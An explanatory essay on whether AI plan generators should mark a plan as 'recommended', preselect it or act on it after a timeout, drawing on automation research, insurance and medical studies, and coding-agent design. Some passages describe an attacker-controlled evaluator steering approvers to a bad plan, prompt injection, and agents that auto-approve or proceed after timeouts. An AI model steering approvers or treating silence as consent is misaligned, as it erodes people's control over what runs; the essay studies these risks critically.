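# Recommended Labels and Defaults When AI Offers People a Choice of Plans

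## What it means to choose among plans written by AI

An AI system that plans a task for someone can write one plan and ask for approval, or write several and ask the person to pick. Some systems that offer several plans also single one out, usually with the word "recommended". A mark is any signal that singles out a plan, such as a label, a badge or a preselected button. Designers have to decide whether to use marks at all. That decision depends on whether people who see a mark still choose among the plans or only approve the marked one.

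Suppose a shop asks an AI to move its order records from an old database to a new one, and the system returns three plans. Plan A closes the shop for a night, copies everything across and reopens on the new database. Plan B runs both databases side by side for two weeks, writing every order to both, before the old one is retired. Plan C moves one table at a time, and the engineers can reverse each move. Plan A is listed first and labeled "recommended", and the engineer in charge clicks on it. She may have read all three plans and decided that losing a night of sales was better than the drawbacks of the other two, or she may have read only the label. The log entry is the same in both cases, but plans B and C affected her choice only if she looked at them.

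The plan generator is the AI system that writes the candidate plans. The approver, here the engineer, has the authority to pick a plan or refuse them all. The evaluator compares the plans and may set the mark. The evaluator can be the generator itself, another AI system or a person, and the engineer may not know which of these put the label on plan A.

### Why anyone wants several plans

Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argues on safety grounds for generating many plans. He proposes an "open agency", which divides up work that an older picture of advanced AI gives to a single powerful agent. That agent holds its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans, and people may get only one chance to set its goals correctly. In an open agency, generative models receive a goal as a prompt and produce diverse plans. Critics, which should be diverse and independent,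 help people compare the plans and select one. Other agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a bounded task, a budget and a schedule, while separate monitoring guides revisions. Most of the generated plans are discarded. The plans must be readable documents because later systems have to act on them, and a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

Drexler proposes open agencies for jobs that need many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and not for tasks a single agent can do well, such as driving a car or playing a board game. He adds that the same pattern works for something as ordinary as travel planning, where the bounded task is making the reservations. He also cautions that an open agency is a set of roles, and one very capable model could in principle fill all of them.

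He claims that separate roles and small steps make imperfect alignment techniques (the methods for getting AI systems to do what people intend) more effective and make failures less catastrophic. Offering several plans helps because the approver can compare them and reject a bad one. If the approver simply takes whichever plan the generator marks, three plans give the same protection as one, but they take three times as much writing and make the screen look more reassuring.

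The approver need not be the one who compares the plans. If an independent critic compared plans A, B and C and then set the label, an engineer who follows it at least benefits from the critic's check, even though she has not made a choice herself. If the generator set the label itself, no second party has checked the plans. Comparing plans can also miss a flaw they all share. If all three omit a backup, ranking them will not reveal the omission, so the approver needs the option to reject all three.

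Critics of roughly this kind already exist. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) describes a second agent inside Jules, the company's coding agent, that reviews every plan no person will review. Google reports that task failure rates fell by 9.5%. This is evidence for having a second agent review a plan, but weaker evidence for having alternatives, since the critic improves a single plan and does not rank several.

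Choosing one of three plans gives the system at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information about what the approver wants, even though a migration plan may run to pages. An approver who always takes the marked plan conveys no information, because anyone could have predicted the choice from the mark. Written objections convey far more, which is a reason to let approvers amend plans as well as pick them.

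### Four ways to single out a plan

Designers can single out plan A in at least four ways, and each asks something different of an engineer who would prefer plan B.

A recommended label endorses a plan without selecting it. The engineer can click on B as easily as on A, but to choose B she has to disagree with the recommendation, and perhaps explain herself later if B goes wrong.

With preselection, plan A is already highlighted and pressing Enter accepts it. To choose another plan, the user has to notice the highlight, move it and then confirm. Plan A is the default, the option that takes effect if the user does nothing or only confirms. A plan can be preselected without any praise. For example, *Refine request_user_input TUI interactions and option UX (#10025)*, a change to the interface of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, adds a box that appears when a user submits a form with unanswered questions.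 The box offers "Proceed" and "Go back", and "Proceed" is the default.

Listing a plan first is the weakest way to signal a recommendation, because the engineer only has to keep reading to see the others. But some plan must come first, so a designer who wants to mark no plan can only shuffle the order, and an approver may read that order as a ranking even if it wasn't meant as one.

The last way is to carry out plan A after a period of silence, so the engineer has to be present and act before the timer runs out to choose otherwise. According to *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, a page in Google's Jules documentation, a user can open each step of a plan, comment on it and click to approve, but if the user navigates away, Jules will eventually approve the plan by itself, so there is "no need to babysit". *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a software vendor's guide, describes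 a similar feature in Codex, where multiple-choice questions are answered automatically after 60 seconds, and advises users to instruct the agent that silence never counts as approval.

Treating silence as refusal is not always cautious. In the code editor Cursor, an agent's request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds, and the agent may then receive a rejection that the user never gave. This came up in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. The agent had asked to plan first, so the rejection meant it went ahead without a plan.

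Recommended labels and defaults often appear together. The planning instructions for Codex, in a revision titled *prompt (#9777)*, tell the model to include a recommended option and to assume that option if the user skips the question, so the recommended option is also the default.

### The scale of automation

Engineers had a vocabulary for these differences long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share the work of operating remote undersea vehicles, and introduced a ten-level scale that researchers still use. The table paraphrases the wording of the scale in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) and applies it to the migration.

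| Level | What the computer does | In the database migration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no assistance | The engineer writes the plan herself |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | She sees every workable plan |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | She sees A, B and C, with no mark |
| 4 | Suggests one | She sees plan A and decides what to do with it |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | She sees plan A and an "approve" button |
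| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Plan A starts in ten minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | She learns in the morning that plan A has run |
| 8–10 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked (8), only if it decides to (9), or ignores the human altogether (10) | She may never hear of it |

Each higher level leaves the person fewer degrees of freedom, as the National Research Council puts it. At level 6, the person can have very little control in practice. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, recounts how the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war.

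The engineer's screen looks like level 3 because it lists three plans, but the computer has also suggested one of them, which is level 4. If her click starts the plan, an engineer who looks only at plan A is working at level 5, and adding a timer would move her to level 6. This wording of the scale has no separate level for a list with one item marked, so the same display can be at different levels depending on what the approver does with it.

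Two ideas from research on automation support this reading of a mark. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses a distinction by Wickens and colleagues between degrees of automation, in which an alarm that also advises the operator how to respond has a higher degree than one that only reports the problem. Putting "recommended" on a bare list of plans adds advice in the same way. The National Research Council, writing about how computers filter information, groups highlighting some items and greying out others with removing items from the display, and on that view a badge on plan A is a mild way of hiding plans B and C.

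The National Research Council itself cautions that the scale's levels are qualitative and relative. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, so more automation must mean less human control. The paper proposes separating the two and aiming for a high level of both. This correction is fair for plan generators, since an AI can write every word of plans A, B and C while the engineer keeps full control over which one runs. If a mark causes trouble, it does so by affecting that control, and the amount of writing the AI did has little to do with it.

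Real systems already mix levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on software in which a person and an artificial agent explore data together through charts, and in 20 of them the agent offers a few options. One system offers several design alternatives in one module and a single recommended next step in another, so its users can at least see which kind of help they are getting, whereas a "recommended" label on one option combines both kinds in a single list.

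How much this matters depends on the task. The National Research Council would limit tasks with more uncertainty and risk to the lower levels of the scale. Handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable results, but the results of instructing a pilot are less certain because the pilot may be unable to comply or may make a mistake. By the same reasoning, a label that nudges the engineer from level 3 towards level 5 matters little on a test copy of the database but more on the live orders.

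### Names for what can happen at the click

The default effect is the increase in an option's share of choices caused by making it the default. If 30 out of 100 engineers would pick plan A from a list with no default, and 50 out of 100 pick it when it is preselected, the default effect is 20 percentage points. This difference alone doesn't show why more engineers pick the plan. One possible cause is status quo bias, the tendency to keep the current or preset option more often than its merits justify.

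Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. Cummings cites an experiment in which people watched gauges while doing a tracking task, with advice from a computer. Of the 40 participants, 39 followed incorrect advice, although they could see indications that contradicted it and could have checked.

Rubber-stamping a plan means approving it without an examination that could have led to refusal, so a person can agree with the recommended label without rubber-stamping. For example, if plan A is labeled as recommended, an engineer who looks for its backup step before approving it, and would have refused it without one, has done a real check.

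She may still not have chosen among the plans. If she examined A carefully and never opened B or C, she did what she would have done with a single plan on the screen. When this is the general pattern, the result is de facto single-plan approval, in which several plans are shown but the outcome depends on which one is marked and hardly on what the plans contain. This pattern can't be detected from one approval. Testing for it requires moving the label from A to B, leaving the text of the plans unchanged, and seeing whether the choices move too. The mark effect is how much more often approvers choose the same plan when it is marked than when it is unmarked, and setting a threshold for it provides a numerical test.

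### Four positions on marking

Some hold that the system should mark the plan it rates best, because a busy approver is better off with its advice. Others would show the plans with no preference, so that the approver has to compare them. A third group would keep marks but limit them, by showing the mark only after the approver has formed a view, marking only some decisions, or having several evaluators mark separately and perhaps disagree. A fourth group suspects that people approve out of habit whether or not a plan is marked, and concludes that safety has to come from something other than their approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives that suspicion some support in its comparison of human and automated review.

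## The case for marking the plan the system thinks best

An evaluator has often compared the three migration plans before the engineer sees them. It may have estimated how long each plan would keep the shop closed and counted the irreversible steps. People who favor marks think the engineer should see the result too. If plan A came out well ahead, she can use that fact just as she can use the length of the outage. Without it, she has to repeat the comparison, probably with less time and less information.

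She may also do better to spend an hour checking whether the best of three sound plans has a backup step than to spend it ranking all three. Following an adviser who knows more can be rational, and she can still refuse. *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations*, a study of insurance marketplaces, defends recommendations on similar grounds, because people can follow them or not and every plan stays on offer.

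### How well people compare plans without help

Health insurance is a useful test of this argument because buyers face several technical plans and a researcher can calculate which one is cheapest. Johnson, Hassin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?*, ran six online experiments using tables modeled on the US health insurance exchanges, the websites where people compare and buy policies under the Affordable Care Act. Participants chose a plan for a family of three. The researchers told them how many doctor visits and how much other medical spending to expect, so nobody had to forecast anything, and analyzed only people who had passed a test on the insurance terms. The right answer was the plan with the lowest annual cost:

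12 × monthly premium + visits × copayment + the smaller of other costs and the deductible

The copayment is a fee for each visit, and the deductible is the amount a family pays before the insurer starts paying. Suppose the family expects nine visits and $900 of other costs. A plan with a $350 monthly premium, a $10 copayment and a $100 deductible costs $4,390 a year. A plan with a $300 monthly premium, a $20 copayment and a $500 deductible costs $4,280, which is less even though the deductible is five times as high. Participants tended to get cases like this wrong because they gave too much weight to deductibles and out-of-pocket costs.

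In the first experiment, 42% of participants found the cheapest of four plans and 21% found the cheapest of eight, which was not significantly better than chance. Paying people for correct answers did not help. Columbia business students did much better, at 73%, and those who said they had used a spreadsheet reached 85%. The other participants did not realize how badly they were doing. They rated their confidence at around 7 on a nine-point scale, and confidence had almost no correlation with being right. Where a designer puts a recommendation therefore matters, because people who think they are choosing well have no reason to look for one.

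In the last experiment, Johnson and colleagues gave everyone a short lesson on calculating annual cost and then compared several kinds of help. One group had a calculator that displayed each plan's annual cost. Another had a "smart default", which preselected the cheapest plan for the family's expected use. A third had both. People in a fourth group lost ten cents for every $100 they overspent, and they took 38% longer than the control group without choosing significantly better. The calculator and the smart default each reduced errors. The average error was $77 for people who had both, compared with $533 in the control group, and they did about as well as the business students.

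Johnson and colleagues argue that people did not accept the default mindlessly, because 21% picked a different plan and those who kept the default still spent 58% to 65% as long on the choice screen as people who had no default. The first figure is awkward support for the smart default, because the preselected plan was always the cheapest, so everyone who rejected it chose worse by the study's own measure. Time on the screen is also weak evidence of comparison, because a person can spend it reading one plan. The website never preselected a bad plan, so the experiment measures what people gain from a correct mark but doesn't test whether they would catch an incorrect one.

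The result for the two aids together is more useful for designing a plan generator. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the calculator made people more willing to accept the default by giving them a reason for it. For the migration, the system could do the same by showing, beside each plan, the estimates it used to choose the marked plan, such as eight hours of closure for A and two weeks of double writes for B. The engineer could then check the ranking.

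### Why an unmarked list still influences the choice

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument that designers can't avoid influencing choices. Under their "libertarian paternalism", people can still pick anything, but whoever arranges the options tries to make them better off "as judged by themselves". *Comprehensive Healthcare for America*, which applies their ideas to US health policy, explains that every choice has a structure, even if that structure is only a starting point. A designer who refuses to recommend anything still decides how many plans to show, which facts to list and which plan comes first. People read a preference into that order, so on this view the designer might as well put the best plan first and say why.

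Massachusetts changed which insurance plans people chose by changing the layout of its exchange, without recommending any plan. Until late 2009, the exchange showed 25 plans from six insurers at once. It then sorted plans into three tiers of coverage, and buyers picked a tier before seeing the six standardized plans within it. Johnson and colleagues cite research by Ericson and Starc, which found that buyers became more sensitive to costs and that some insurers' market shares changed by a factor of two.

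The argument is strongest where people who don't choose a plan must still be given one. US insurance marketplaces renew coverage automatically, and *Estimated Plan Enrollment Outcomes After Changes to US Health Insurance Marketplace* reports that more than 80% of enrollees stay in the plan the marketplace picks for them. The renewal rules could place lower-income people in plans that were objectively worse than others open to them, so the study recommends a smart default. A marketplace that renews coverage automatically needs some rule for picking plans, and a rule that ignores which plan is better is hard to defend as neutral.

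A database migration is different because it can usually wait. A workable default is to do nothing until the engineer picks a plan, which favors none of the three. Even where some influence is unavoidable, a designer can choose how much to exert. Having to list some plan first doesn't justify preselecting it.

Supporters of marks also appeal to candor. If the system lists the plans in the evaluator's order of preference without a label, the ranking still affects the engineer, but she doesn't know it exists and can't ask what it is based on. If the recommendation is open, she can disagree with it. This is a good argument against concealing a ranking, but it supports less than its defenders sometimes want, because one sentence under the plans would disclose the preference as fully as a highlighted button. Candor also requires the mark to reflect how strong the preference is. If plans A and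 B scored nearly the same, a badge on A alone would mislead her about the evaluation.

### What a label adds to a ranked list

A trial in California happened to compare a hidden ranking of plans with an open one. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) studied Medicare Part D, the US program through which older people buy prescription drug insurance from private companies. Buyers in California had 22 plans to choose from. The researchers invited 29,451 patients of a large physician group and randomly assigned the 1,185 who joined to three groups before the 2016 deadline for changing plans.

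The control group saw a reminder of the deadline and links to public advice. The other two groups could use software that imported their list of prescriptions and showed, for every plan, an estimate of their total spending and Medicare's star rating for quality. The software sorted the plans by an "expert score", a weighted average of these two figures. One group never saw the score and had no explanation for the order. The other saw the score and a "recommended for you" label on the top three plans. The score gave that group no extra facts about the plans, since both groups could see the two figures used to calculate it.

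In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. Access to the sorted list alone raised this by 1 percentage point, which could easily be noise, and access to the list with scores and labels raised it by 8 points. The difference between the two versions was significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that the label caused the larger increase is only suggestive. People who had the labeled version also cut their expected costs by $94 more than the control group did. The estimate for the unlabeled version was about half as large, and Bundorf and colleagues could not rule out an effect of zero.

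They convert the effect on switching into a "persuasion rate", the share of people the tool persuaded to switch among those who used it and would not have switched otherwise. They divide the 8 points by the 81% of the group who logged in, then by the 72% who would not have switched without help. The result is about 14%, compared with 1% to 7% in two earlier studies of persuading consumers.

The label did much less to direct people towards the plans that carried it. In the control group, 39% ended up in a plan that would have been among their top three. That share was 5 to 6 points higher in both software groups, but neither increase was clearly different from zero. On these estimates, the label therefore added about one point at most, with a wide margin of error. The recommendation seems mainly to have prompted people to reconsider the plan they already had. A single label on a list of three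 plans might well direct people more than three labels on a list of 22 did.

The time people spent choosing also suggests that a recommendation doesn't end deliberation. Three quarters of the control group spent more than an hour choosing, and access to the labeled version raised that share by 8 points. Among people who logged in, those with labels used the software more intensively than those without. In Stanford FSI's *Machine-learning expert recommendations can influence Medicare Part D choice*, Bundorf said she had expected recommendations to save time, but she concluded that people became more engaged in the decision. However, an engineer whose job is stalled until they choose has more reason to hurry than these people, who had no work waiting on their choice.

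The participants were also wealthier, better educated and more used to computers than most people on Medicare, and even the control group switched plans almost three times as often as people do nationally. Bundorf and colleagues estimated who would respond most to the software and found that those people were the least likely to sign up. SIEPR's *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a policy brief on the trial, estimates potential savings of up to $680 million if the tool were available to everyone, but warns that those with most to gain were less likely to use it. Supporters of marks can take this as a reason to put the recommendation on the main screen, where people see it without asking. But it also means that the trial provides the least evidence about the people who would then rely on the recommendation most.

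### Whose priorities the mark contains

Advice can help people learn what a plan costs or covers, and it can help them form a view of how much each feature should matter. Bundorf and colleagues call the first effect learning and the second interpretation. The expert score added no facts, so any extra response to it had to come from interpretation, with people taking from the score a view of how to trade cost against quality. The researchers' model of the choices is consistent with people being unsure about both the plans and their own priorities.

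They warn that simple advice can pull people with different needs towards the same choice, and that whoever builds the algorithm has to decide which preferences are right. Learning the weights from what similar customers chose would avoid imposing an expert's values, but would also copy those customers' mistakes.

Researchers also dispute whether buyers make as many mistakes as they seem to. Johnson and colleagues cite Abaluck and Gruber's finding that only 12.2% of older people pick the most cost-effective drug plan. Ketcham and colleagues, as described by Bundorf and colleagues, object that some of these apparent errors may reflect plan features that researchers find hard to observe, such as customer service. If they are right, a default based on cost would move some people away from plans they had good reasons to prefer.

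In the migration example, learning and interpretation should be treated differently. The evaluator may well be better than the engineer at estimating that plan A needs eight hours and that plan B doubles the number of writes. But whether a night without sales is acceptable in exchange for a simpler migration depends on the business, and the engineer may know that a big promotion starts that evening. Marking a plan only as "recommended" merges the estimate with the priority. If the mark is instead "recommended if the shop can close for one night", she can reject the priority and still use the estimate.

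### Labels and timers in coding agents

OpenAI instructs Codex to put its recommended option first when it asks a multiple-choice question, and to add "(Recommended)" to that option's label. The label therefore openly marks the option that the order favors, as it should under the argument from candor.

The planning instructions are also meant to save the user's attention. In one revision, *Plan prompt (#9877)*, the model must try searching the code before it asks about anything it could probably find there. When it asks, it offers two to four options, including a recommended default that fits what the user seems to want. The later *plan prompt (#9975)* separates facts the model can discover from preferences it can't, and requires the model to ask about preferences early. The recommended default goes with the preference questions, so the model has to propose answers to exactly the questions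 its own research can't settle.

Both revisions kept a more contentious rule from the earlier instructions, that a skipped question counts as consent to the recommended option, but required the model to record the choice as an assumption. This is an improvement because someone reading the plan can see which choices were made by default, though it only helps if they read the plan before the agent acts.

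In July 2026, people objected strongly to a change in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Starting with version 2.1.198, it continued by itself if a user left a multiple-choice question unanswered for 60 seconds. Claude Code has a tool for asking these questions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, it asks one to four at a time, each with two to four options, and they are especially common while Claude is planning.

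One angry blog post, timonweb's *make claude code wait for your answer again*, complained that its author had taken longer than that to pick a lunch order. On the forum Hacker News, one user described the questions as a last defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Others there understood the reason for the timer, including one who had left Claude Code to work for hours and come back to find that it had stopped early on to ask something. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) gives the same reason for wanting a timer.

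Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who made the change, apologized in the Hacker News discussion. He had heard from many users that questions were blocking long jobs, and colleagues who tried the timer had liked it. He said the feature should have been optional and included in the list of changes. He had not really intended the question tool as a safety gate, he said, but realized that it had become one for some users. The engineer with the migration plans could easily make the same assumption, since a question that halts the work looks like a request for permission, whatever its designer intended.

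Version 2.1.200 made the timer optional. Anthropic announced in its release notes that questions would "no longer auto-continue by default". Accounts of the episode differ on whether the timer had accepted a preselected option or told the model to use its own judgment. According to Anthropic's settings reference, when the optional timer runs out, Claude Code submits "whatever options you had already selected". The timer therefore does not accept an option just because it is recommended. If the user has selected nothing, Claude presumably has to continue without an answer. The reference describes the current setting and does not cover version 2.1.198.

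Critics of marks can object more broadly that once a system has recommended a plan, going ahead with it when nobody answers looks like a small step. OpenAI took that step in the same instructions that called for the recommendation. Silence is also poor evidence of what a person wants. In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that a question expired while he was typing his answers, that the agent carried on as if he had skipped it, and that his answers disappeared.

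A supporter of marks can accept all of this complaint and still want the label. The Medicare software recommended three plans and enrolled nobody. The engineer's screen could recommend plan A and wait as long as necessary for her to choose. The complaint does apply to a timer that carries out the marked plan, and to the smart default if confirming it takes no thought.

Jobs can still stall while waiting for an answer, and designers have begun to address this without treating silence as approval. In Claude Code, the timer is now off unless the user or the user's organization turns it on, and a downloaded project's settings files can't turn it on. Anthropic has also added a setting for sessions that nobody is watching. With it on, Claude Code refuses any action that would have needed a person's approval and continues with the rest of the work. The setting also removes the question tool, and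 a session still in planning mode can't leave it by itself.

Codex moved more slowly. Its timer depends on an optional field that the model can include with a question, and according to Mercer, a request for a simple off switch was still open on July 31, 2026. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that questions in the terminal version had become asynchronous by September. A question can stay pending until the user answers, and the model then continues with that answer.

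## The case for showing plans without a preference

When plan A is marked as recommended, the engineer has to judge both whether it suits the shop and whether to trust the evaluator that marked it. Opponents of marks think the second judgment tends to replace the first because it takes less work. If the evaluator's last twenty recommendations went well, she has a decent reason to choose A without reading B and C.

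Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, separates the same two judgments in medical diagnosis. A doctor using a diagnostic system has to work out what is causing the symptoms and why the system gave its answer. The explanations AI systems give with their advice mostly help with the second task. Similarly, a paragraph on why plan A beat the others would help the engineer understand how the evaluator reasoned, but it wouldn't help her choose between B and C.

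### One marker and several proposers

Drexler wants diverse generators to write the plans and diverse critics to help people compare them. Marking one plan as recommended can undo much of that diversity. Suppose three independent AI systems each write a plan, and an attacker controls one of the systems. Approvers who picked at random would run the attacker's plan one time in three, and approvers who read the plans should do better. If the attacker also controls the evaluator that marks a plan, and eight in ten approvers take the marked plan, the attacker's plan runs at least eight times in ten. An attacker who controls only the evaluator has to choose among plans that honest systems wrote, but can still steer most approvers to the worst of them.

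Honest mistakes concentrate in the same way. An evaluator that underestimates the cost of closing a shop will do so in every migration it assesses, while engineers who compare plans themselves will make different mistakes. But a sound evaluator may catch a bad plan that a tired engineer would have picked. The effect of a single marker therefore depends on how reliable it is and how many people follow it.

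### How doctors' recommendations affect patients' choices

Medical researchers have studied how many people follow a recommendation, especially in "preference-sensitive" decisions, where the best treatment depends on what the patient values. One such decision is how to manage early-stage prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation can cause impotence and incontinence. Active surveillance avoids those side effects, but the patient must live with an untreated cancer and keep returning for tests.

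*Empowering Patients as Decision Makers* (Scherr, 2017) followed men with this diagnosis at four US Veterans Affairs hospitals. All of them received a written guide to the options before seeing a urologist, and the researchers recorded the appointments. When the urologist recommended surgery or radiation, 97 of 118 patients (82%) had it. When the urologist recommended surveillance, 2 of 37 (5%) had surgery or radiation. Of the other 56 patients, who heard no clear preference, 14 (25%) had surgery or radiation. The preferences patients stated before the appointment had no detectable relationship with the treatment they received.

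The urologists' recommendations followed age and the Gleason score, a grade of how aggressive a tumor looks under the microscope, rather than patients' preferences. They recommended surveillance to two of the 41 patients who had leaned toward it. They asked patients how important sex was to them in only 12% of appointments.

This study was observational, and the men gave their preferences before they knew they had cancer, so some had good reason to change their minds. The urologist's recommendation still predicted treatment after Scherr adjusted for age, Gleason score, hospital and preferences. A few patients refused the recommendation, including a younger man who chose surveillance because he could "not afford to miss work right now", which is the kind of fact that a marker often doesn't reflect.

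Experiments can separate the effect of advice from the effect of the medical facts behind it. In *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) asked 201 people, mostly students, to imagine they had torn a knee ligament. The participants read about surgery and physiotherapy, which are equally successful for most people with this injury, and rated their preference. They then heard a simulated consultation in which a physician recommended one of the two, chosen at random. Preferences moved toward the recommended treatment, although participants knew that their own preferences should count. Meinhardt and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people followed a recommendation for a treatment that was less promising for them.

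In another experiment, researchers asked 102 inpatients with schizophrenia and 101 with multiple sclerosis which of two hypothetical drugs they preferred, then gave each patient a fictitious clinician's recommendation for the other drug. About 48% of the patients with schizophrenia and 26% of those with multiple sclerosis took the advice. They were less satisfied with their decision than those who kept to their first preference. Because the experiment compared each patient's final choice with their own earlier one, some of those who switched may have changed their minds even without the advice.

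A badge on a screen probably influences people less than a doctor's advice does. The labeled Medicare software persuaded only about 14% of the people it could have persuaded. But the risk is similar to the one in the medical results. An engineer with good reasons to prefer plan B may set them aside when she sees the label on A, and be less happy with the result.

Standards for patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help patients compare treatments, advise against showing a preference. *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) defines a balanced aid as one that presents the options "in a way that does not favor one option over another". An earlier review for the same standards, *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013), explains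 why. People facing uncertainty or hard trade-offs tend to save effort by using mental shortcuts, which makes them more likely to respond to how the information looks than to what it contains. The review also recommends that aids be complete, which can mean listing "doing nothing" as an option.

These standards cover the decision aid but not the conversation that follows. The men in the prostate study had all read a decision aid, but their urologists' recommendations still had the most influence on their choices. Similarly, an unmarked list of migration plans would do little to protect the engineer from the AI's influence if she then asked it which plan it would pick.

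### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

Miller proposes a different role for AI, which he calls evaluative AI. He introduces it with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you reasons for and against it, but never gives an answer. Miller argues that most decision-support software behaves like Bluster.

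An evaluative system first helps the person filter out unlikely options, without naming a best one among those that remain. The person then picks an option to examine, and the system sets out the evidence for and against it. She can ask for the same on another option, or for the trade-offs between any two. She decides when to stop and which option to take.

Miller's example is a prototype tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool shows that the lesion's location on the back, its color, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color count against it. The engineer could use a similar tool to examine plan B. It would show her that the shop stays open throughout, but that writing every order twice for two weeks could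 leave the two databases inconsistent. She could then compare B with C, a comparison that a defense of plan A would have left out.

The design follows research showing that experts tend to use intuition to reach a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anesthesiologists, in which trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This finding slightly weakens the case against labels, because a label could supply that first conclusion. Miller would answer that systems that recommend an option rarely provide the evidence against it, so the person has nothing to test it with.

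Miller limits his proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently, have time for and must answer for. He concedes that people who ignore an AI's explanations may also ignore its evidence, and that his method will probably take more mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise accepts that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. Miller also says that evaluative AI doesn't help people work out how much each outcome matters to those affected. The engineer would still have to find out for herself what a night of lost sales means to the business.

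Early tests are encouraging but mixed. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version that calculates how strongly each piece of evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis. People using it made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people who received recommendations or only explanations. They were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to reject the AI when it was right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found no difference in accuracy, although recommendations led people to require less evidence.

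Koon (2025) generalizes the idea in *A Beautiful Mind*, arguing that tools for reasoning should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that they help a person think but stop before the conclusion. Such a tool might present arguments against the user's view, simulate the results of different plans, or show which small change would alter an outcome. Koon contrasts this with "recommend and defend", and worries that as complexity grows and AI becomes more capable, people will come to defer to systems whose reasoning they can't follow. The paper does not test the principle.

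An AI can stop before the conclusion and still write a whole plan. In one of Koon's examples, a firefighting tool proposes a plan, which the user can "patch" by editing its conditions and adding or deleting goals. For the migration, the AI could draft all three plans in full, answer questions about them and rewrite plan C on request, as long as it left the choice to the engineer.

### People who ask for a recommendation

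Many people don't want to be given only a list of options. *Navigating Treatment Selection in Acute Severe Ulcerative Colitis* quotes a patient who found it "disconcerting" when doctors laid out all the options and asked the patient to choose. "I didn't go to med school!" the patient said. *What would you recommend doctor?* analyzes consultations in which clinicians told women with early breast cancer that two treatments offered equal survival and that the choice was theirs. In 8 of 25 cases, the patient or her partner tried to hand the decision back to the clinician, and one patient did so five times.

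In *Patient and physician views of shared decision making in cancer*, most patients wanted a recommendation from their doctor, while most physicians were negative or ambivalent about giving one.

Many people don't want a recommendation, though. ABC News' *End-of-Life Advice Not Always Welcome* reports on research in which people who make medical decisions for others watched two videos about withdrawing life support. About 56% preferred the version in which the doctor gave an opinion, and 42% preferred the one without. Patients or their companions asked for a recommendation in about a fifth of the prostate appointments, and those patients were more anxious about cancer than the others. When Miller polled the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but the friends were hypothetical and the audience had no real decision to make.

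Patients who want advice often say they lack the expertise to choose. That applies more to a shop owner who has no technical staff but has to approve the migration than to the engineer. It is a good reason to let people ask for a recommendation, but a weaker reason to show one to everybody, including the large minority who would rather not have it.

### Requiring people to choose

Under active choice, nothing is preselected and the person has to pick an option to continue. The best-known evidence comes from retirement savings. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) studied a US company that had required new employees to say, within 30 days, whether they wanted to join its savings plan. The company later changed to the usual arrangement, in which employees who did nothing were not enrolled. Three months after being hired, 69% of employees had enrolled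 under active choice, compared with 41% under the usual arrangement. Savings under the usual arrangement would have taken 30 months to reach the pattern that active choice produced in three months.

Many of the employees who stayed out under the second system had evidently put off deciding, so staying out was poor evidence of what they wanted. But the study compared active choice only with a default of doing nothing, not with a recommendation, and employees who have to tick a box may still do so without much thought. According to the researchers' model, active choice works best when people want different things and tend to procrastinate, while a default works better for people who know little about the subject. The engineer fits the first description better. Her screen could show three unselected plans and a "none of these" option, with the Enter key disabled until she picks one.

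European law already restricts some ways of favoring one choice. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms since February 2024, forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidelines on giving certain choices more prominence, but the article does not ban the practice outright. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because it considered the design of the blue checkmark deceptive. A coding agent that shows plans to one engineer is probably outside Article 25, because the Act defines online platforms as services that spread their users' content to the public.

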